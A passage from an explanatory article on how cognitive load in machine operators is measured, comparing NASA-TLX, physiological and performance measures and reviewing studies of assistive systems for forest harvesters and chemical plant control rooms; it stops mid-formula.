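# Cognitive load on machine operators and whether AI assistants reduce or add to it

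## What cognitive load is and how it is measured in machine operators

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's attention and working memory. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and use at once, such as an alarm code they have read on a screen and are about to look up in a manual. The term cognitive load comes from educational psychology. Ergonomists, who study how people and their work fit together, use the term mental workload. They took up the idea of mental workload in the 1970s and 1980s, at first to find out how much mental work pilots still had to do in automated aircraft. Researchers who study factory work often treat the two terms as one.

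Cognitive load matters in industry because people who run complex machines have to watch many signals, remember procedures and decide quickly. Vendors now offer AI assistants to lighten that work. This software informs, guides or advises operators, who keep control of the machine. Some assistants are chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language using a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. Others are decision support systems, which diagnose faults and recommend actions that the operator may accept or refuse.

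Whether such software reduces cognitive load depends partly on how load is defined, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review for the field of human–computer interaction, cites a count of 68 definitions. *Cognitive Ergonomics of Assembly Work from a Job Demands–Resources Perspective* (Wollter Bergman, Berlin and colleagues, 2021) points out that ISO 10075, the international standard on mental workload, does not define the term. Most definitions, however, treat load as the relation between a person's limited capacity and the demands that tasks place on it.

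### One operator at one machine

An operator running an injection moulding machine, which presses melted plastic into a steel mould and makes a part every thirty seconds, has to divide her attention between the melt temperature, injection pressure, cycle time and finished parts. While she checks one part for cracks, she may well miss a drift in the pressure. When an alarm sounds, she has to remember its code while she looks for the right page of the manual. She also tries to remember what the pressure was a minute ago, to tell whether it is still rising. If a colleague asks her something at that moment, she will probably forget either the code or the earlier pressure.

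Older theories treat attention as a single pool divided among tasks. Babaei and colleagues contrast them with psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, in which two tasks interfere more when both need the eyes than when one needs the eyes and the other the ears. This is why a driver copes better with spoken directions than with written ones. The same should hold at the moulding machine, where an operator can listen to instructions while watching the mould but has to look away to read them on a tablet. Noise in the factory hall may spoil this advantage.

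Time pressure makes all of this harder. Wollter Bergman and colleagues interviewed 50 assembly workers at three Swedish companies, nearly all of them on lines with a fixed pace. The workers had between about one and a half and seven minutes per product, and a visible clock usually counted down to the next one. Novices in particular found the clock stressful and distracting, and unusual product variants reduced the time left. One worker resented having to "start calculating math while you're supposed to be building". Still, the interviewees often emphasized that their job strained the body much more than the mind.

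### Load from the task, from the display and from learning

The educational psychologist John Sweller founded cognitive load theory, which separates load by its source. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) briefly summarizes the theory.

- *Intrinsic load* comes from the task itself. A moulding fault with four possible causes that affect one another is hard to reason about, however well anyone presents it.
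- *Extraneous load* comes from the way information reaches the person. If the alarm screen shows only a code, and the explanation sits in a binder across the hall, the walk and the remembering add nothing to the diagnosis.
- *Germane load* is the effort that builds skill, as when the operator works out why a cold mould gives short parts and will recognise the pattern next time. Sweller later stopped counting it as a separate type and described it as the capacity that a learner spends on the intrinsic load.

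An assistant can remove extraneous load without any loss to the operator. Taking over the intrinsic part of the task is riskier, because operators also learn by working through hard faults, and those who stop doing so may lose the ability to do the task unaided (deskilling).

### Why the lowest load is not the best one

Underload is a demand so low that attention drifts and reactions slow. If the moulding machine runs without a fault for five hours, the operator has almost nothing to do and looks at the readings without taking them in. When the alarm sounds, she has to go from near idleness to a full diagnosis in seconds.

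Early research on workload dealt almost entirely with overload, because an error in an aircraft can do so much harm. Researchers in other fields then found that performance also drops when load is too low. The relationship is usually drawn as an upside-down U, with performance rising with load up to a middle range and then falling. Babaei and colleagues found that most publications on workload in their field rely on this assumption, and they give reasons to treat it with caution. Load affects performance, but failing at a task also makes people feel more loaded. People also try harder when a task gets difficult, or lower their goals, so their results look steady while the strain grows. The curve supports only the modest conclusion that reducing load helps an overloaded operator and may harm one who was already half idle.

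### What an assistant can do to load

An assistant can remove load, move it or add to it.

An AI assistant reduces cognitive load when it removes work without leaving it for someone to do later. For example, if the alarm screen at a moulding machine shows what the code means alongside the last hour of pressure readings, the operator no longer has to remember either.

An AI assistant moves load when the operator stops doing a task and starts watching or checking instead. For example, a decision support system may display a message that the mould heater has failed and should be replaced. The operator no longer has to search for the cause, but she has to judge whether the diagnosis is right, which takes much of the same knowledge. A novice may not be able to check it at all. Watching is also the sort of monotonous work that leads to underload. If the operator stops checking, or follows wrong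 advice, she is relying on the system too much.

An AI assistant adds to the operator's cognitive load when using it takes attention. She may have to take off her gloves to type a question, read six paragraphs to find one number, or work out why the advice contradicts the gauge.

One assistant can do all of these during a single fault, in which case only their combined effect matters. Cao (2025), in *Cognitive Augmentation Technologies*, compared three ways of teaching people a job: video, virtual reality and a talking robot that used AI. Video required the least mental effort and virtual reality the most, with the robot in between. Cao also found that people who relied too heavily on the AI's guidance had a higher load and a higher risk of error.

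### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

Researchers measure cognitive load by asking the operator, measuring how well the operator works, or recording signals from the operator's body. Asking is by far the most popular method, and the standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes how Hart and Staveland built it in the 1980s from 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. They define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a certain level of performance, so it depends on the operator's skill and perception as well as on the task.

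After the task, the operator rates six scales from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. Here are the ratings that the moulding operator might give for an hour of fault-finding, before and after her company installs a polite and patient chatbot that changes nothing except her mood:

| Scale | What she rates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | how much thinking, remembering and looking the task took | 70 | 70 |
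| Physical demand | how much bodily activity it took | 20 | 20 |
| Temporal demand | how much time pressure she felt | 60 | 60 |
| Performance | how well she did (a low number means success) | 40 | 40 |
| Effort | how hard she had to work for that result | 60 | 60 |
| Frustration | how irritated, stressed or insecure she felt | 50 | 20 |
| **Average** | | **50** | **45** |

The six ratings in the first column average 50 (300 divided by 6), and those in the second average 45 (270 divided by 6). The company could report a ten per cent cut in workload, although the task needs as much thinking as before. The average would also have been 45 if a chatbot had cut mental demand from 70 to 40 and left her just as frustrated.

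Hart and Staveland wanted a weighted average. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the operator picks the one that contributed more to the load. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it, from 0 to 5, and the score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. If our operator gives mental demand a weight of 5, temporal demand 4, effort 3, frustration 2, performance 1 and physical demand 0, her score is 61 before the chatbot and 57 after it. The same answers yield 50 or 61, depending on the method. Most researchers now skip the weights, according to Kuo and colleagues, because the extra step takes time and has no clear benefit. Readers comparing two studies have to check which score each used.

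### What critics say about NASA-TLX

The worked example shows the objection that matters most for AI assistants, that a single total hides which scale moved. Kosch and colleagues, quoted in *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), count this among the "hidden cost" of the questionnaire. This happened in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), where people predicted how demanding a task would be with AI help and then did the task with that help. Their average prediction matched their average experience, but on three of the five items, including mental demand, the task was more demanding than they had expected.

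Another objection is that averaging the ratings makes sense only if the step from 30 to 40 is as large as the step from 70 to 80, and nobody has shown that it is. Hart and Staveland conceded that their numbers might not have this property. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as load rises, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more load than a score of 60. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) examined the same problem formally in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*.

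Five scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, which can cause mistakes. Hart and Staveland recognized this risk. In their tests, people who answered on a computer gave ratings 7 points higher on average than people who answered on paper, a larger difference than the apparent improvement in the example above.

Babaei and colleagues also ran their own test, in which 98 people typed sentences with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn. One group had 1,000 milliseconds to select each set of letters, and the other had 500. The faster version took about twice as many steps per letter (11.8 against 5.6), but its average NASA-TLX score was 48, against 52 for the slower version, a difference well within chance. They conclude that the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect real differences in difficulty.

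This result is weaker than it looks, because twice as many steps at twice the speed takes nearly the same time per letter. It was a little under six seconds in both groups, so the participants may not have felt much difference. Each participant also saw only one version. Hart and Staveland noted that people rate a task by comparing it with similar tasks they remember, so they recommended giving everyone a common reference task. Scores do differ when the contrast is strong. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* covers 19 articles on a computer task that imitates a pilot's duties, and reports average scores of 25.3 for easy versions (ranging from 10 to 56) and 62.8 for hard ones (45 to 77). Because these ranges overlap, a single score of 50 from one factory means very little. Comparing the same operators' scores with and without an assistant is much more informative, provided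 that the researchers publish all six scales.

### Errors, time and a second task

Errors and completion time can be measured without a questionnaire, and factories care about them anyway. But these measures can miss high cognitive load because operators compensate for it. The moulding operator may keep her scrap rate flat through a bad shift by concentrating much harder, and the strain won't appear in the figures until she can no longer keep up.

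Researchers can estimate this spare capacity by giving the operator a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds while she works. The more the machine occupies her, the slower she responds. The method is sensitive, but the tone also takes attention and can raise the load it is meant to measure. Second tasks that suit a running production line are also hard to find.

### Signals from the body

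Researchers like bodily measures because they can be recorded continuously and do not depend on the operator's opinion. Three common ones are pupil size, heart rate variability and skin conductance. Pupils widen with mental effort. Heart rate variability, the small variation in time between heartbeats, tends to shrink under load. Skin conductance, how well the skin carries a weak electric current, rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly.

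All of these measures also respond to things other than cognitive load. Pupils react to light, so Ma, Monfared and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Cognitive Workload Using Physiological Measurements*, kept the lighting almost constant while people assembled a small engine in three stages of rising difficulty. They could use data from only 17 of their 25 participants, partly because corrective lenses disturbed the recordings. Two of the ten pupil and heart metrics they tried changed reliably with difficulty. Pupil size was much the stronger of the two, but experienced assemblers' pupils were narrower in the hardest stage than in the middle one. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils were also widest at moderate difficulty. A narrow pupil can evidently mean that a task is easy, that the person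 is good at it, or that the person has stopped trying.

Physiological measures agree poorly with questionnaires. In *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep*, the correlation between skin conductance and NASA-TLX was 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and could easily have been due to chance. For heart rate variability, *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding* gives the usual correlation with NASA-TLX as 0.10 to 0.30. The researchers found 0.64 to 0.79 in their own data, which they attribute mainly to comparing three sharply different conditions.

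### One experiment with all three kinds of measure

Fogelberg, Cao and Thorvald (2025), in *Cognitive ergonomics*, put a questionnaire, a bodily signal and performance side by side in an assembly task. Thirty-three people learned to build a 3D-printed drone from a video, in virtual reality or from a conversational robot, eleven with each method. They then built it again without instructions. The researchers counted errors, took the time, recorded heart rate variability with a clip on the ear, and asked for a rating of mental effort from 0 to 150. (They chose this single scale over NASA-TLX because it is quicker to fill in.)

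The group that learned from the video rated its effort at 25 on average and finished in three and a half minutes with almost no errors. The robot group rated its effort at 46 and took nearly four minutes, with one error. The virtual reality group rated its effort at 71, took over eight minutes and made six errors. That group had never handled the real parts before, which may explain much of its difficulty.

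Across all participants, the effort rating correlated at 0.70 with time and 0.51 with errors, and errors correlated with time at 0.57. Heart rate variability had almost no correlation with the rating (0.01) or time (0.07), and a weak one with errors (−0.20). However, Fogelberg and colleagues had usable heart data from only 27 people, whose averages differed more than tenfold, and they calculated that the test had a 28 per cent chance of finding an effect if there was one. Most participants also finished within four minutes, which may have been too soon for the heart to respond. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using heart rate variability to measure load. The large gap between the video and virtual reality groups probably accounts for much of the correlation between ratings and performance, so that result also calls for some caution.

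Measures of cognitive load often disagree, which suggests that load is not a single hidden state that all good measures track. They also disagreed in an experiment on AI recommendations in a chemical plant control room. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) concluded in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* that general workload is poorly defined as a measurable quantity, and they advised particular care in judging an individual operator by several measures at once. The claim that an assistant reduced cognitive load is therefore incomplete until one knows what the researchers measured. Lower ratings of load are fairly good evidence when accompanied by fewer errors and faster work, but alone they may mean only that people liked the assistant.

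### Situation awareness

Situation awareness, which none of these measures captures, is an operator's understanding of what a machine or plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. To test it, researchers freeze a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask, for example, what the melt temperature was, whether it was rising, why the pressure had dropped, and what would happen in the next minute if nobody stepped in. They compare the answers with the simulator's records. The best-known version of this test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. It needs a simulator, since nobody can freeze a real moulding machine halfway through a cycle, and the interruptions disturb the work.

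An easier alternative is to have people rate their own awareness, as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique does with ten items on a seven-point scale. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* reviews 46 studies of people who work beside robots, of which two used this technique and more than half used NASA-TLX. Self-rating is flawed here because an operator who has missed something does not know that she has missed it. If an assistant takes over the diagnosis, she may report less effort, less frustration and full awareness, yet be unable to explain why the pressure dropped.

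## Forest harvesters: a machine that needs thousands of control inputs an hour

A forest harvester is a wheeled machine with a crane about ten metres long. A head at the end of the crane grips a standing tree, saws through it, pulls the trunk between knives that strip off the branches, and cuts it into logs. One person in the cab controls all of this with two joysticks and a panel of buttons, usually working alone and sometimes at night.

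Much of the research deals with thinning, which means removing some trees so that the rest have more room to grow. In Nordic forests nobody marks the trees beforehand, so the operator has to decide which ones to take while driving and steering the crane, and avoid damaging the trees that stay.

### One tree, step by step

Gellerstedt's *Operation of the Single-Grip Harvester* (2002) uses interviews with 20 operators to describe the work. Gellerstedt also asked instructors, teachers and union representatives in Sweden how long each part of it takes to learn.

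1. *Choose a tree.* The operator weighs spacing, species, size, damage and whether there is a gap for the tree to fall into. In a first thinning, 60 to 70 per cent of the trees to cut are obvious, because they are damaged, stand in the machine's path or crowd a neighbour. The rest take judgement, and operators need about five years to become fully skilled at thinning.
2. *Steer the crane to it.* The operator follows the tip of the crane by eye, and can look away to plan for two or three seconds at most. People learn this in two to three months. After that their hands do it with little conscious thought.
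3. *Fell it.* A tree of 15 to 18 metres hits the ground about five seconds after the saw starts. Attention peaks here. Gellerstedt noticed that operators blinked only after the saw had started, when the tree began to fall and when it landed.
4. *Strip and measure the trunk.* The head pulls the trunk through at about four metres a second and measures its length and diameter. The operator looks out for rot, bends and thick branches, which are hard to see at that speed.
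5. *Cut it to length.* An on-board computer proposes each cut from a price list for logs of different sizes and qualities. It relies on the operator for the quality, though. She has to judge the two lowest logs while the tree is still standing, remember her verdict and enter it with a button. Then she accepts the proposed cut or moves it.
6. *Plan the next move.* The logs have to lie in sorted piles where the next machine can pick them up, and the harvester should stop where its crane reaches as many trees as possible. Operators take several years to get good at this.

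These steps overlap, so an operator may pick the next tree while the head is still stripping the last one.

### Four thousand inputs and the radio news

Gellerstedt also recorded the controls of one operator, who had more than 15 years of experience, during four half-hour periods of thinning. The operator activated the lever functions about 4,000 times an hour, which is more than once a second and about 50 times per tree. Many of these inputs were made at the same time, and the operator was handling the controls for 88 per cent of the working time.

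This was one person on a machine from around 2000, so the exact number means little for other operators. Instructors told Gellerstedt that the most skilled operators use the fewest inputs per tree. In the doctoral thesis *Analysing the human–machine–forest interaction in cut‑to‑length harvesters*, Pohjala (2026) still describes the work as mostly manual and puts these machines in general at level 1 on a scale of automation from 0 to 5.

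The evidence on whether harvester operators are mentally overloaded is mixed. In Gellerstedt's earlier research, their heart rate variability was very low, which suggests a high load. Yet the same operators could recall the radio news and explain what they were doing without stopping work. Steering had become so automatic that they could not describe where the crane functions were on the levers and had to demonstrate them. Late in the day's second three-hour stint, they took longer to swing the crane out to a tree, probably because they were becoming less alert.

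Gellerstedt concluded that vision is the bottleneck. Under Wickens's theory, the radio interferes little because it uses only hearing, while nearly everything in the job uses vision. Any assistant that shows its information on another screen therefore competes for visual attention, which is what the operator has least of.

Gellerstedt also suggested that the machine could fully automate simple hand movements, such as steering the crane's tip. Gellerstedt favored advice over automation for choosing trees and placing the harvester, because those decisions probably make the job attractive and too much automation could lead to underload. Manufacturers have since built both kinds of help.

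### What makes the work harder

Forest owners in several European countries are moving from pure conifer stands to mixed ones, which cope better with pests, storms and drought. In *The Effect of New Silvicultural Trends on Mental Workload of Harvester Operators*, Spinelli, Magagnotti and Labelle (2020) tested how this change affects operators' mental workload. Thirteen men, from students to operators with 20 years of experience, worked on a training simulator for half an hour in each of two virtual forests. One was almost entirely conifer. For the other, the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the conifers with broadleaved trees and added an undergrowth of young ones. Red paint marked the trees to cut, so the operators did not have to choose them.

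The average NASA-TLX score rose from 32 to 56. Mental demand contributed most to the score in both forests, but effort and frustration made up a larger share in the mixed one. Several operators mentioned the dense undergrowth, which blocked their view and got in the way of the crane.

Output was 40 to 57 per cent lower in the mixed forest than among the conifers, and 48 per cent lower on average, but the trees to be cut there were also half the size. Dividing output by tree size gives about 52 trees an hour among the conifers and 54 in the mixed forest, so overload evidently did not slow the operators down. The difficulty showed in their ratings and mistakes. Damage to trees that should have been left untouched rose from 7 to 23 events per session, although the simulator counts every contact, however light.

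All 13 operators did the conifer forest first, so tiredness may have raised the second score. The heart data do little to settle this. Spinelli and colleagues compared 16 measures in each half of the session, and only one of the 32 comparisons was statistically significant, which is no more than chance would produce.

Slopes seem to add load too. In *The mental workload of harvester operators working in steep terrain conditions*, Szewczyk, Spinelli and colleagues (2020) put eye-tracking glasses on one operator with ten years of experience while he thinned Douglas fir in the Apennines. His eyes jumped between points 15 times per log on a 9 per cent slope and 42 times on a 47 per cent slope, where he also rested his gaze longer on each point. The researchers interpreted this as a much higher mental load. He may also have had more to look at, since on steep ground he scanned the surroundings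 as well as the trunk. They did not ask him to rate his load, and one operator is too few to show whether steep slopes generally increase it.

### Steering the tip instead of the joints

On an ordinary crane, the operator controls each joint separately, so to move the tip in a straight line she has to move several joints at once, in the right proportions. With boom-tip control, she uses the joystick to direct the tip. Sensors in the hydraulic cylinders track the position of each joint, and software calculates how far every cylinder has to extend. John Deere released the first version for forest machines in 2013, and other manufacturers soon followed.

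Two Swedish trials published in 2025 tested boom-tip control on harvesters. In *Boom-tip control reduces novice operators’ time consumption for crane work with harvesters*, Manner, Mörnberg and Ersson (2025) recruited 18 vocational school students with zero to four weeks of harvester experience. Each student steered the head to 13 standing trees in a fixed order, gripping and releasing each one, three times with boom-tip control and three times without. Half of the students started with each system.

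The students needed 232 seconds on average without boom-tip control and 210 with it, a saving of 9.5 per cent. Each week of previous experience also saved 22 seconds, so for these beginners the system saved about as much time as a week of practice. The comparison is fair, but the task left out much of what makes thinning hard, since the students did not have to fell trees, choose trees, or manoeuvre a trunk between the remaining ones.

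The other trial, *The effect of boom-tip control on harvester time consumption in Picea abies* (Manner and Lundström, 2025), timed two professional operators during ordinary clear-cutting. The operator with 40 years of experience worked 10 per cent faster with boom-tip control, while his colleague with 15 years was no faster. Each man worked in his own stand, using joint-by-joint control first and boom-tip control afterwards, so differences between the plots may have influenced the result. The saving was also only just statistically significant.

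Both trials measured only time. The research teams suggest that easier steering could reduce the operator's mental load, especially in thinning, but neither team asked operators about their mental load or recorded physiological signals. Experienced operators steer almost without thinking, so easier steering might save them seconds without freeing much attention. Beginners still have to think about each joint, so they have more to gain.

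### A map of trees that stand too close

The Thinning Density Assistant, which Finnish manufacturer Ponsse is developing, helps the operator choose which trees to cut. A laser scanner on the front of the cab maps the surrounding trunks as the harvester works. A separate screen shows the map, with dense areas in red and the stumps of felled trees as white dots, along with the number of trees remaining and the distance to the previous machine track. The operator sets the target density and decides for herself which trees to cut.

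Pohjala, Kankare and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a mobile LiDAR-based thinning density assistant*, tested the assistant with five operators in four stands in central Finland. The operators felled 4,967 trees on plots with and without the assistant. The researchers filmed the work from inside the cab and timed each step. They expected the assistant to lower the operators' load but not to increase output.

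Average time per tree fell by 1.2 per cent in first thinnings and 1.0 per cent in later ones, and neither change was statistically significant. The operators differed a good deal:

| Operator | Years of experience | Change in time per tree, first thinnings | Change in time per tree, later thinnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | −1.8% | −1.6% |
| D | 4 | +4.5% | +3.7% |
| C | 15 | −6.0% | −5.1% |
| A (new to the assistant) | 19 | −0.4% | −0.3% |
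| E | 30 | −1.3% | −1.1% |

The saving came from reaching for the next tree, where one would expect the map to help. This step took 6.3 seconds on average instead of 6.6. Operator D lost time during felling, which took him about a second longer per tree. Pohjala and colleagues suspect that some operators paused to plan, or to check whether the felled tree had turned white on the map. If so, the assistant had given them something extra to watch.

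On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, the two operators under 30 reported a much higher mental load than the three over 30 (44.5 against 22.5), with or without the assistant. The assistant made no significant difference to either group, though with it the younger two found decisions and planning slightly easier and the older three reported slightly more effort and stress.

With five people, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm. The questionnaires are also weak evidence because the operators took them home, and some returned them several weeks later, rating the work from memory.

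The screen may be part of the problem, because the operator has to look away from the crane, find the same trees on a flat map and match them to the trunks outside while doing other work. Pohjala's thesis calls this a poor way to present the information and suggests voice guidance, vibration or images overlaid on the operator's view. Voice guidance would let the operator keep watching the crane.

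### How much of this is AI

Boom-tip control solves a geometry problem many times a second. It neither interprets the forest nor gives advice, so it is not AI in any strong sense. The on-board computer that proposes where to cut is closer to a decision support system, but it works from measurements and a price list. The Thinning Density Assistant is the most like AI of the three, since it detects trees in laser data and uses them to draw a picture of the stand, but it leaves the judgement to the operator.

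No operator in these trials worked with a system that picks the trees itself, but an experiment in Pohjala's thesis imitated one. People marked the trees for removal with paint, and four operators with at least ten years of experience thinned marked and unmarked plots. Output was 2.7 to 2.8 per cent higher on the marked plots, but the difference was again not statistically significant. The markings helped the operators leave the right number of trees standing. The experiment did not measure load, so it cannot show whether being told which tree to cut reduces it.

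Whether an AI assistant reduces the operator's load would depend on how often it is wrong. Pohjala reports that operators worry their load will increase if they have to keep double-checking, confirming or dismissing suggestions. Gellerstedt's machine already had a similar problem. It could saw the logs automatically, but the saw was set to manual because the operator could not react in time when the computer chose the wrong place to cut.

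### Whether novices gain most

Researchers often say that assistants help beginners most. The best evidence for this comes from forwarders, which collect the logs and carry them to the road. Manner and Lundström summarize earlier trials in which vocational students did crane work 25 to 30 per cent faster with boom-tip control, while seven professionals saved about 6 per cent on loading and unloading. Some of that gap is probably due to the different tests, since the students did a standardised exercise and the professionals did their normal jobs.

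The harvester trials do not show the same pattern. The students saved 9.5 per cent, about as much as the man with 40 years of experience, though on a different task.

For the Thinning Density Assistant, the evidence for the claim is mostly the operators' opinions. The two younger operators rated its overall usefulness at 8.5 out of 10, and the three older ones at 3.3. But an operator with 15 years of experience made the biggest saving, and one of the two younger operators worked more slowly with it. None of the five was a real beginner. The article on the trial treats them all as fully trained, whereas the thesis assumes that the two younger ones were still learning.

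The thesis also compares the gap between the fastest and slowest operators. In first thinnings, the gap shrank from 12.5 to 7.9 per cent with marked trees but grew from 22.0 to 26.4 per cent with the assistant. One explanation is that a painted tree removes a decision, which helps operators who are slow to decide, while a map gives them one more thing to interpret, which takes skill. However, both experiments were small and involved different people.

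Experience may protect operators from load less than expected. In the simulator, men with 20 years of experience were 27 per cent more productive than beginners, but the mixed forest raised their NASA-TLX scores at least as much. An assistant that lowered the load of difficult thinning could therefore help experienced operators too.

### When the relief goes to one member of a crew

On steep slopes, crews often use a cable yarder, a winch that hauls felled trees along a cable on a moving carriage. *Quantitative and qualitative workload assessment in steep terrain forest operations* (2022) describes a trial with five workers in the Italian Alps. The crew alternated daily between steering the carriage by remote control and letting it travel to programmed stops by itself. This is simple automation without any AI, but the researchers measured every crew member's workload with both NASA-TLX and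 heart rate variability.

The winch operator clearly benefited from the automation. His average NASA-TLX rating fell from 6.3 to 4.3 on a scale of 0 to 10, mostly because mental demand, physical demand and frustration dropped. His heart rate variability rose, as expected with a lower load. Before, he had to guide a distant carriage that he sometimes could barely see, while keeping in radio contact with a colleague over the noise of a diesel engine. With automation he pressed a button and could do something else until the carriage arrived, with little to check.

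Nothing changed for the worker who felled the trees and attached them to the cable. The researchers conclude that the load went up slightly for the man who cut the trunks into logs, because the trees now reached him faster. The evidence for this is weak, since his questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly and his heart rate variability was only about 2 milliseconds lower on automated days, compared with a change of more than 8 for the winch operator. Still, a faster machine plausibly puts more pressure on the next worker in line, which a study of the winch operator alone would not have detected.

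The researchers suggest giving the log cutter his own machine, or even having one person run both that machine and the winch, but say that switching between the two jobs might bring back the mental load that the automation had removed.

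## Chemical plant control rooms: alarm floods and AI recommendations

Unlike forest harvester operators, whose hands and eyes are busy nearly all the time, chemical plant control room operators may have little to do for hours, because an automatic system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at their set levels. When something breaks, they have to work out the cause from on-screen alarms that may arrive faster than anyone can read them.

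According to *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, one or two operators often run an entire plant, sometimes in 12-hour shifts. They cannot keep every reading in view, so they depend on alarms to know where to look.

### One fault, many alarms

An alarm sounds when a reading crosses a limit that engineers have set. The parts of a plant depend on one another, so a single fault can push many readings over their limits, one after another.

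Plants fill the space above the liquid in a methanol tank with nitrogen because methanol vapour can explode when it mixes with air. If the nitrogen valve sticks while a pump is drawing methanol out, the alarm for low nitrogen flow sounds first, then the one for low tank pressure. If nobody acts, the safety system may shut the plant down, which sets off alarms on the pumps, heaters and compressors further along.

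An alarm flood is a burst of alarms too large for operators to deal with one by one. They have to work back from a long list of symptoms to a cause, and silencing and acknowledging each alarm takes up more of their time. Nuisance alarms, which need no action, also get in the way. So do standing alarms, which stay active after an operator acknowledges them. They clutter the list and may hide a new alarm.

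Most of the cognitive load in an alarm flood is extraneous. When forty alarms sound instead of one, a stuck valve is much harder to find but no harder to understand.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

The best-known British example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disrupted the plant that morning, and the operators spent the next few hours trying to keep it running. Meanwhile, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid eventually overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare. One pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

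The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published the official report in 1997. Its investigators found that the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds. About 87 per cent of the plant's alarms were high priority, so the priorities did little to help the operators pick out the important ones. The investigators also criticised the screens for lacking an overview that could have shown the operators that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. Human Reliability also names poor prioritisation and delayed responses to alarms as contributing causes.

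### How many alarms an operator can handle

The standard reference on alarm systems is EEMUA 191, a guide published by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. It gives these rates for one operator:

| Situation | Alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running | fewer than one in 10 minutes | very likely acceptable |
| | one in 5 minutes | manageable |
| | one in 2 minutes | probably too demanding |
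| | more than one a minute | very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | fewer than 10 | should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | hard to cope with |
| | more than 100 | excessive, and operators will probably stop using the alarm system |

Alarms at Milford Haven came at a rate of 250 every ten minutes. Even if the two operators had split them evenly, each would have faced more than 12 times the number that the guide considers manageable.

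These rates are only a rough guide to load, because ten alarms can be too many if several need a complicated response. Human Reliability warns that companies often focus on the average rate, which can look acceptable at a plant that has severe floods. Human Reliability divides the response to an alarm into four stages: noticing it, diagnosing the cause, choosing what to do and doing it. Fewer and clearer alarms help mostly with noticing, while decision support systems are meant to help with diagnosing and choosing.

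### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers from Italy, Ireland, Austria and Denmark built such a system and tested it on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). The simulator had 80 alarms, including nuisance alarms, and three screens. One gave an overview of the plant, another showed a chosen section in detail, and the third held the alarm list and other aids.

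Ninety-two volunteers took part, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Polytechnic University of Turin. After a five-minute video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each of them dealt with three faults, which took 15 to 18 minutes each. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 with increasing support:

- white alarms, with procedures in a paper booklet
- alarms coloured yellow, orange or red by priority, with the same booklet
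- coloured alarms, with the procedures on a screen
- coloured alarms, with the procedures on a screen and an AI panel that recommended what to do

The last two groups differed only in the panel, so comparing them shows what the AI added. Everyone faced the faults in the same order:

1. *The pressure fault.* The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails and the nitrogen stops flowing. The operator has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow.
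2. *The nitrogen fault.* The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime so that the pressure does not drop too far.
3. *The cooling fault.* Cooling water fails in the section that recovers heat from the product. Nobody can repair this from the control room, so the operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone out into the plant. Until the 18 minutes are over, the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating. This is the only fault that causes an alarm flood.

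Because the order was fixed, participants met the hardest fault when they had the most practice but were also the most tired.

### How the AI panel reached its advice

The panel described in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) combined two kinds of AI. One is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links the plant's readings, possible faults, possible actions and their consequences over time. The other is reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. The two worked together in four steps.

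1. *Look for a contradiction.* When the automatic control is on, nitrogen should flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour. If the measured flow is much lower, the network looks for a fault that would explain the difference, such as a failed control valve. It checks again ten seconds later. If the readings still do not fit, it tries another explanation, such as a failure of the main nitrogen supply.
2. *Compare the possible actions.* The network predicts the next ten minutes, one minute at a time, and estimates how likely each kind of accident is after each action. Each accident also has a price. The researchers put a tank explosion at about one million dollars.
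3. *Choose an exact value.* The network works with ranges, so it might recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A program trained by reinforcement learning then proposes a precise figure, in this case 5.6. In training, its score fell the further its settings left the plant from the target.
4. *Display the advice.* The panel shows the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps, sometimes before any alarm has sounded. A box blinks when the advice changes. The operator clicks to accept the advice and then carries out the steps herself.

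In the second step, the network calculates what decision theorists call expected utility. For an action *a* the formula is:

EU(a) = U(a, h₁) × P(h₁ | e) + U(a, h₂) × P(h₂ | e) + …

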